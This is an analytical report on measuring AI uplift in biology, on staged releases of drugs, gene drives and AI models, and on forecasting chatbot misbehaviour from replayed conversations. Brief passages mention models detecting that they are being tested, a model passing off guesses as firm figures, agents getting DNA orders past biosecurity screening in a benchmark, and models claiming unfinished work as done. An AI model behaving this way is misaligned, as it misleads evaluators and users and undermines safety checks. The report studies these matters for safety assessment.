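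| Test | What testers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Compare the model's answers with those of experts | What the model knows | Whether a user could ask the right question or carry out the answer |
| Agentic benchmark | Give the model tools and a long task on a computer | What the model can do by itself | Whether the result would work in a physical laboratory |
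| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to plan an attack with the model and rate its help | Where the model is useful to experts, and where it goes wrong | How well the experts would have done without it |
| Controlled uplift trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the model | How much the model changes what those people achieve on that task | What other users, newer models or real attackers would achieve |

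No test measures what a malicious person would achieve, because letting people attempt an attack would be unethical. Researchers instead give participants harmless tasks that need similar skills, and ask forecasters what the results imply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. A smaller increase in likelihood than in uplift makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who already have the skills.

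### Benchmarks and expert ratings

OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test years before forecasters expected. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones, so even experts average 22%. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58% on the test.

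Agentic benchmarks come closer to practical work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three kinds of task: programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA, and getting DNA orders past the screening meant to stop dangerous ones. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. The researchers also ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, which assembled the intended DNA.

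Without a physical check, a score can be too high or too low. Anthropic plans to stop using one test of DNA design because its automated grading may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

In expert red-teaming, specialists directly judge how much a model helps. Anthropic asks them to rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two rated the same model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Experts may overrate a model on subjects they know less well. Several who tested an earlier model told Anthropic that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

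### The Active Site trial

A controlled trial compares what people achieve with and without AI, so it does not rely on such impressions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory up to that time. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

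The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. All took a four-hour course in using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Firewalls kept the other group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

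Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing particles of a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received only a goal for each task, so they had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

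Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but this was just short of statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). But the study included several such comparisons, which made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

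Counting only completed tasks hides partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. AI therefore seems to have helped people start tasks and get further, even though it did not help more of them finish within eight weeks.

### Why nine completions prove so little

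With only nine completions in total, luck could easily have produced or hidden a difference. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. If novices without AI have a 6.6% chance of finishing, between two and nine people in a group of 76 would usually finish.

Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 between the two completion rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are thus compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

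The trial was large enough for the results its designers expected. They had assumed that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it, a gap that a trial with about 75 people per group would probably detect. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the tasks proved much harder, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 350 people per group, by the standard formula.

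The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. This provided much more information than the nine completions, since cell culture alone had 95 successes. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

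This estimate is better evidence than the completion rates, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it assumes that a gain on one task is informative about the others. The upper limit is the most useful result because it makes a fivefold gain per task unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, although it does not rule out a doubling.

### Larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much bigger effect. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

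The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

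With 57 participants, the evidence looks broader than it is. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered the questions for six of the eight benchmarks, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the longer programming tasks. Some participants had helped test language models before, which may have made them better at using AI than most novices.

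A very small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had already tried to measure practical skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five using only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four.

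After a second attempt, four people had succeeded with AI. The paper reports three successes for the internet group, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone. The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such a trial. For example, it showed that a task is uninformative if most people can finish it without AI. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem.

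### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between the computer study and the Active Site trial comes from the tasks. A benchmark gives credit for each correct answer, but a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. AI also helps most when the hard part is finding information. In one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and AI no longer gave an advantage, with the internet group scoring 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think the paper provided much of the help that participants would otherwise have got from AI. But this result is less reliable than the others, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

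Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, researchers found that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that did not have one.

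Many users also failed to use the models effectively. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. Participants seem to have overruled or misread good answers, though they had little way of knowing which answers were good. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Yet participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

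When Active Site's participants asked the models for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable supplies. These participants ordered materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that incorrect advice was frequent. A 2026 model recommended the correct DNA pieces and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

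Bad advice held participants back, as did poor manual skill, so better advice from current models could produce a larger uplift if the trial were repeated. Nobody can tell from the transcripts how much larger, because participants who received the right advice would still have had to carry it out.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The Active Site results partly support this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But few people in either group completed the core tasks, even with supplies and a fully equipped laboratory, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle to the more complex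 work.

### Tests of newer models

The models in these trials are now more than a year old. Later evidence comes largely from planning exercises, in which people write a plan but don't carry it out. Earlier planning exercises had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024 that found no significant uplift, and a later one that found an uplift of 2.53 times from Anthropic's Opus 4.

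In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no experience of weapons, wrote plans for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Plans written with Claude Mythos Preview contained 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than plans written with the internet alone. No one produced a complete plan. Having fewer mistakes leaves less for a skilled person to correct, but a plan with even one would still fail. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be difficult to carry out.

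Another exercise tested whether AI could replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic asked six teams to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. With Claude Mythos 5, two of the three teams without such a specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

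The result is striking, but it comes from very few teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without it would take the top two places one time in five by chance. If specialists normally do better, the result is more surprising. Every team used the model, so the graders' estimate is the only comparison with work done without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Together, the exercises suggest that AI now narrows the gap in planning between trained biologists and specialists, but they provide little evidence about novices.

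The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's red-teamers saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1, which sometimes presented guesses as firm figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A trial limited to novices could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

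Other developers' models also show strong knowledge, but the results do not establish its practical effect. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which OpenAI applies extra safeguards. In an earlier experiment with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a harmless DNA-copying method over several rounds of laboratory work. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from experimental results, but it does not show that a beginner could run the experiments.

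The choice of comparison also affects these results. In April, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, which shows how much AI has changed what people can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another AI developer, Reflection, instead compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, when novices used them to plan how to reconstruct a virus. This shows only the marginal risk, which is the risk the new model adds beyond that of a model already available.

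### Why it is hard to prove that an ability is absent

A successful test can show that a model has a particular ability. When a robot ran o4-mini-high's scripts and assembled the right DNA, the result showed beyond reasonable doubt that the model could write such scripts. A failure would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or a more patient user.

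Testers try to reduce doubt about low scores by getting the best performance they can from a model. They give it tools and time, refine their prompts, and use versions trained without the usual refusals. Even these versions sometimes refuse or perform poorly on dangerous biology, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which is another reason to doubt a low score.

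Trials with people have a similar limitation. A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none, and the width of its confidence interval matters more than whether the result is significant. Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gave novices material help, though it acknowledged that its trial was small, included a significant outlier and did not reach statistical significance. Those weaknesses are better reasons to draw no conclusion. The trial also involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun trials that include it for more capable models.

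A large enough trial can rule out effects above a certain size, as the Active Site trial did for very large gains. But that limit applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since better-trained users or specialised biological tools could change it. Trials could also overstate the risk, because a fully supplied laboratory may make the work easier than it would be for a real attacker.

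Success in a test also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since the Active Site trial shows that a model that answers written questions well may give a beginner little help in the laboratory. Both high and low scores therefore leave developers uncertain. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it applies safeguards as though the model could.

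More trials would reduce the uncertainty, but they are subject to the evidence dilemma. Active Site's participants received two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, during the eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session.

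## Field trials and staged release

A staged release lets developers learn what a technology does outside the laboratory by giving it to small or trusted groups first and widening access as evidence comes in. Each step has to be small enough that the worst likely result would be tolerable, but large enough that a problem would probably show up. Developers also need to wait long enough between steps for harms to appear, and have a way to stop if they do.

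Waiting between doses matters even within a single step of a trial. In 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. The drug took roughly an hour to cause a reaction, so the first symptoms came too late to protect the others. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators now advise giving a new drug to one person first and watching for reactions before giving it to anyone else.

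### Drug trials and thalidomide

Drug makers have the most practice at increasing exposure in stages. The table below lists the phases that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes, with typical numbers of participants. The last column gives the chance that a harm affecting one person in 10,000 would occur at least once if everyone in the group took the drug.

| Phase | People | What it tests | Chance of at least one case |
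|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Safe doses and how the body handles the drug | 1% with 100 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs that the drug works, and common side effects | 3% with 300 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and less common side effects | 26% with 3,000 |
| 4 | Thousands or more, after approval | Rare and long-term effects | 95% with 30,000 |

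Much of this system entered American law because of thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness, among other things, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept refusing to approve it without better safety data. The American manufacturer had meanwhile supplied tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients in what the company called a trial. Records were so poor that officials later struggled to trace who had taken the drug.

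Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Manufacturers already had to submit evidence of safety, but until then a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. Under the new law, the FDA had to approve each drug, and manufacturers had to show through well-controlled studies that it worked. The law also tightened controls on human trials and generally required participants' consent.

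Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that it worked would not have stopped it. Even a careful sequence of trials could have missed the harm, because the drug damages an embryo only during about two weeks of early pregnancy, and a trial of any size could have included no women at that stage. Partly because of thalidomide, the FDA advised from 1977 to 1993 that early trials exclude most women who could become pregnant. This protected participants but left doctors knowing less about how new drugs affected women.

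### What a trial of 3,000 people can miss

For harms that could affect any participant, the number of participants limits how rare a harm a trial can detect. Under the rule of three, which Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, a trial in which 3,000 people take a drug and none develops liver failure is still compatible with a rate of up to 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

Suppose a drug harms one in 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them is harmed is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the trial would probably miss the harm. If ten million people later took the drug, it would harm about 1,000 of them. In practice, the chance of seeing a case is lower because many participants receive a placebo. If only 1,500 of the 3,000 take the drug, the chance falls from 26% to 14%.

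Even when a side effect occurs during a trial, one case may not be enough to reveal it. Doctors would notice a single case of a very unusual disease, but one extra heart attack among 3,000 middle-aged patients would look like chance. Larger trials would help, but they would expose more people before anyone knows the drug is safe and delay it for those who need it. Regulators instead approve drugs knowing that some harms will be discovered only afterwards, as has happened repeatedly. This is tolerable partly because a patient can stop taking a drug, and the drug does not spread from one patient to other people.

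### Why a small release of a gene drive may not stay small

Gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, lack both of those protections. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. In a common design, the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria, either by making mosquito populations collapse or by leaving the insects unable to carry the parasite.

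The arithmetic shows why caution about the size of a release buys so little. Assume that the copying always works, that the drive does not weaken the mosquitoes and that they mate at random. If a share *p* of the relevant chromosomes carries the drive, the share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − *p*)².

Starting from 1%, the drive passes 90% in eight generations, whereas an ordinary gene with no advantage would stay near 1%. Starting from 0.01%, the drive takes 15 generations. A release a hundred times smaller therefore delays the result by just seven generations, and a mosquito generation lasts only weeks. These figures assume an ideal drive. Real drives copy imperfectly and often weaken their carriers, and a very small release may die out by chance, but the drives researchers want for malaria come closest to the ideal.

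*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (National Academies, 2016) nevertheless recommends a pathway much like the one for drugs. Its phases are preparation (0), laboratory work (1), field research (2), staged environmental release (3) and surveillance (4). Researchers decide at set points whether to continue, and can return to an earlier phase if they find something unexpected. The National Academies adapted this pathway from the World Health Organization (WHO), which updated its own advice in *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021). On the WHO's pathway, mosquitoes move from small indoor cages to large outdoor cages or geographically isolated sites, and then to a series of larger open releases.

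The phases of testing become harder to separate at the first open release. GeneConvene's *How will mosquitoes with gene drive be tested?* acknowledges that for a drive meant to persist, the phases may be better thought of as "a continuum of expanding releases". Some of that expansion would come from the mosquitoes spreading on their own, whether or not anyone had reached the next decision point.

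### Islands or self-limiting drives

In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) complain that regulators treat a small, contained trial as if it were deployment across Africa. Their group at the University of California wants to test a gene drive on an island. They describe local officials who are overwhelmed by long guidelines and cannot find anyone to explain them. They also found that local WHO staff knew little about the WHO's own guidance.

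The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt also thinks that trials should have happened years ago, but he objects to trials of self-propagating gene drives. Esvelt (2025) argues in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation* that releasing one "isn't a trial – it's deployment". One pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could carry the drive past a natural barrier, and people might move the insects on purpose, as someone once smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand. The only well-demonstrated way to undo a drive is to release another one that overwrites it. Esvelt would start with localised drives, which become more common near the release site and then fade over the generations.

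In their *Response* (2025), Lanzaro and Kormos argue that such a trial would test the wrong product. Localised drives need repeated releases, which they consider too expensive for much of rural Africa, and may spread unpredictably. Genetic surveys show that mosquitoes on the islands they propose rarely mix with those on the mainland or even on neighbouring islands. They add that a few escaped insects are unlikely to transform a whole species, because even the kind of drive they favour must reach a minimum share of the population to take hold.

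That last point is hard to reconcile with their own description of the drive as "highly invasive" and able to spread from very small releases. The genetic surveys are good evidence that mosquitoes seldom cross the sea unaided, but much weaker evidence about what people might carry across once they had a reason to. Lanzaro and Kormos are right that testing a localised drive cannot show how a self-propagating one spreads. It could still show whether modified mosquitoes survive, find mates and block the parasite in the wild, and if they failed at any of these, nobody would need to take the larger risk.

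### Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium funded largely by the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. Its project there came closest to following the phased pathway but ended for other reasons. It planned to begin with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, and in 2019 it released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana. The next step used fertile males that would produce almost all male offspring, which reduces biting because only females bite.

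Target Malaria reports that the national biosafety and environmental agencies authorised this step in July 2025, and that an ethics committee and the villages agreed. On 11 August, the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. The modification was not expected to persist or spread beyond the area, according to *Release of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2025), a statement by IRSS, the Burkinabe institute that ran the work.

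A week later, police sealed the institute's laboratories and searched staff for mosquitoes in their pockets, as Kupferschmidt (2025) recounts in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*. The government ended the project on 22 August. Researchers killed the mosquitoes in the insectary, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

False rumours, including one that the mosquitoes would sterilise people, had helped turn opinion against the project. In a passage of Kupferschmidt's report reproduced on the blog jmason.ie, a security analyst links such stories to Russian networks and says they suit a military government keen to show its independence from the West. The analyst works for a centre funded by the US Department of Defense. Some of the opposition was domestic and public. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports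 that a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release.

The step was biologically cautious, but the project did not continue after it. A week in the field also produced very little evidence about the mosquitoes. Other developers could learn that permits from every relevant agency may not protect a trial if the government above those agencies changes its mind.

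As of 2026, no one had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads Africa Needs Data on Gene Edited Mosquitos*. Target Malaria still works in Uganda with strains that carry no drive, but it has no release planned there. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the cancellation upset the Ugandan team's plans. A project in Tanzania has made mosquitoes that block local malaria parasites, but only under laboratory containment, according to Imperial College London. The most likely site for a first trial may be an island. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with the University of California group. The UC Davis Vector Genetics Lab reports that group members first visited the island of Annobón in March 2026 to collect mosquitoes and look for sampling sites.

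### Whose consent counts

People can refuse to join a drug trial or drop out of one, but village residents cannot opt out of exposure to mosquitoes released there. The institute in Burkina Faso sought individual consent only from those who took part in research activities, and relied on a community agreement for everyone else. Moloo (2018) had already questioned this approach, arguing that videos of supportive villagers did not show that Target Malaria had obtained "free, prior, and informed consent", which requires that people be able to say no before work begins.

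Requiring every resident's consent would give each of them a veto, and *Reinventing malaria control* calls obtaining it effectively impossible. Community agreement avoids the individual veto, but someone must decide who speaks for the village and how much opposition is enough to stop a release. One village also can't agree on behalf of the next. This matters little if the modification stays within the trial area, so Esvelt would ask only the communities there about a localised gene drive. A self-propagating drive could reach everyone who lives alongside the species, and Esvelt accepts that consulting millions of people across a continent isn't feasible.

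Blocking a trial also affects people who had no say. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and in Africa about three-quarters of the dead were children under five. These deaths are a strong reason to run trials, but they do not settle which government or community may accept the risk on behalf of its neighbours.

Consent in medicine also includes the right to withdraw it. Burkina Faso's government did so after a week, and could reasonably expect insecticide and time to remove the modification. If a government withdrew consent for a working gene drive, the drive might already have crossed the border. Even a small release of a self-propagating drive therefore seems to need agreement from neighbouring countries first, whereas a localised drive could go ahead with the consent of those hosting the release. *Think Global Health* also suggests that independent African-led groups should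 run the trials, so that developers do not judge their own product.

### GPT-2

AI developers can widen access by releasing larger models over time, admitting more users, or loosening safeguards. OpenAI took the first approach with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The model could continue a passage in fairly fluent prose, and OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It therefore published a version with about 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

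OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how credible readers found the model's text, how reliably software could detect it, and whether extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Some researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt, and others worried that it would keep outsiders from studying the model. It is hard to say who was right, because nine months without clear evidence of misuse could mean either that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing or that misuse went unnoticed. The delay did give researchers time to study the model before its full release. But anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could stop at any step but could not withdraw the versions it had already released. Rivals also limited how long it could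 wait. In August, two young computer scientists announced that they had reproduced the full model with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, by giving access only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use the model to find and fix security flaws, with up to $100 million in free usage. Mythos had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

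The aim was more to protect software before attackers had similar tools than to find out whether the model was safe. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". If the first users repaired flaws faster than others found them, they could reduce the hazard for everyone who came later, whereas the hazard in a drug trial stays the same while researchers learn about it.

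Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. This shows that early access was useful, but the count does not measure how many of the flaws the partners had fixed, or how many of them attackers would have found. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

A week later, Anthropic took a much bigger step by introducing Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, for the public, as Poireault (2026) reports in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*. US export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5 until the government let Anthropic restore it for a set of American organisations. Access could be interrupted only because users had never been able to download the model, as they could with GPT-2.

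Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the latest Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Security teams and biologists can apply for the less restricted version. Since the public can now use the same model, Anthropic's staged release depends on whether the safeguards hold, rather than on keeping a dangerous ability within a small group. The original partners were poorly placed to test the safeguards because they had no reason to attack them.

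### What small releases cannot reveal

Adversarial users are a harder problem than rare side effects, because one person who breaks a model's safeguards can publish the method for others to use. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is able and willing to do this. A trial with 1,000 ordinary users has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to ten million people would include about 100. Vetting trial users makes the trial even less informative, because vetting is meant to keep such people out. Expert red-teaming before release helps, but a few dozen specialists working for weeks may not find what a large crowd finds over months.

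Other effects arise only once use is widespread. A trial of an antibiotic in 3,000 patients can show whether it cures them, but not how quickly resistant bacteria will spread once millions take it. Similarly, a few hundred people who use a chatbot to apply for jobs may write better letters and get more interviews. But if every applicant uses one, employers may stop trusting letters, and the advantage would disappear. A larger trial would not help much unless it covered most of the applicants in one job market.

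Scale also matters for gene drives, because an effect on predators might appear only after mosquitoes become scarce across a region. Researchers need to know what to look for, but *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* finds current guidance vague about which ecological signs to measure, over how large an area and for how long.

Finally, a trial of one product gives little warning of what competitors will do. Anthropic reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on a test of multi-step cyberattacks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but these scores are only loosely comparable because each company used its own tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. At least two other models therefore appeared to have comparable abilities within months of the first restricted release, and the trial with the 50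 original partners could not have shown how the developers of those models would control them.

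## How well assessments predicted what happened after release

Predictive validity is how well the result of an assessment matches what later happens. To measure it, someone has to record a prediction before release, measure the same thing afterwards, and check whether the prediction was more accurate than a simple guess. Few assessments of powerful technologies allow this. Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, so there are no results to compare with the cage experiments. Biological attacks are too rare to check the results of uplift trials against. Medicines have a much longer record, because regulators keep collecting safety reports after a drug goes on sale.

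### Medicines as a benchmark

Nicholas Downing and colleagues published the main study in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017. HealthDay (2017) reports that they followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. These were 183 conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 biologics, which are made using living cells or organisms. The researchers counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), and a public safety notice from the FDA.

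By February 2017, a median of 11.7 years after approval, 32% of the drugs had had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety notices. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs and drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit.

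How often FDA approval failed depends on what counts as a failure. Important new risks emerged after approval for about one drug in three. But the FDA judges only whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks, and most new warnings change how doctors use a drug without reversing that judgement. Of the 222 drugs, 3 were withdrawn, or just over 1%. Neither figure includes harms that nobody has noticed.

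The rate of safety events also depends heavily on how they are defined. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, 36 of which (69%) later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on a label, which Downing and colleagues did not count in their *JAMA* study. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an action of the three kinds they did count, compared with 32% in their study.

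A developer that runs its own chatbot can count many kinds of misbehaviour within weeks of release, so it can check its predictions about them without waiting years.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or claiming to have finished work it had not done. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast. After release, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with the new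 model and compared the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues used earlier conversations to forecast the last three. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. Afterwards, before looking at the results, they revised the GPT-5.4 predictions because they had improved the simulation.

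OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covered nine of the 20 behaviours. Where the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the usual tests in 54%.

These percentages come from only 13 cases. Simulation predicted 12 correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed those tests, so the scores could not indicate a rise or a fall. Without these three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Counting the three as misses is still fair, because developers cannot use a test that every model passes to detect a growing problem.

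A developer also learns only after release which behaviours changed by that much. Across all 27 comparisons, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with 9 right against 8. Simulation was therefore better at detecting large changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release, but the 13 cases with large changes are too few to estimate how much better.

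### Where the forecasts failed

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

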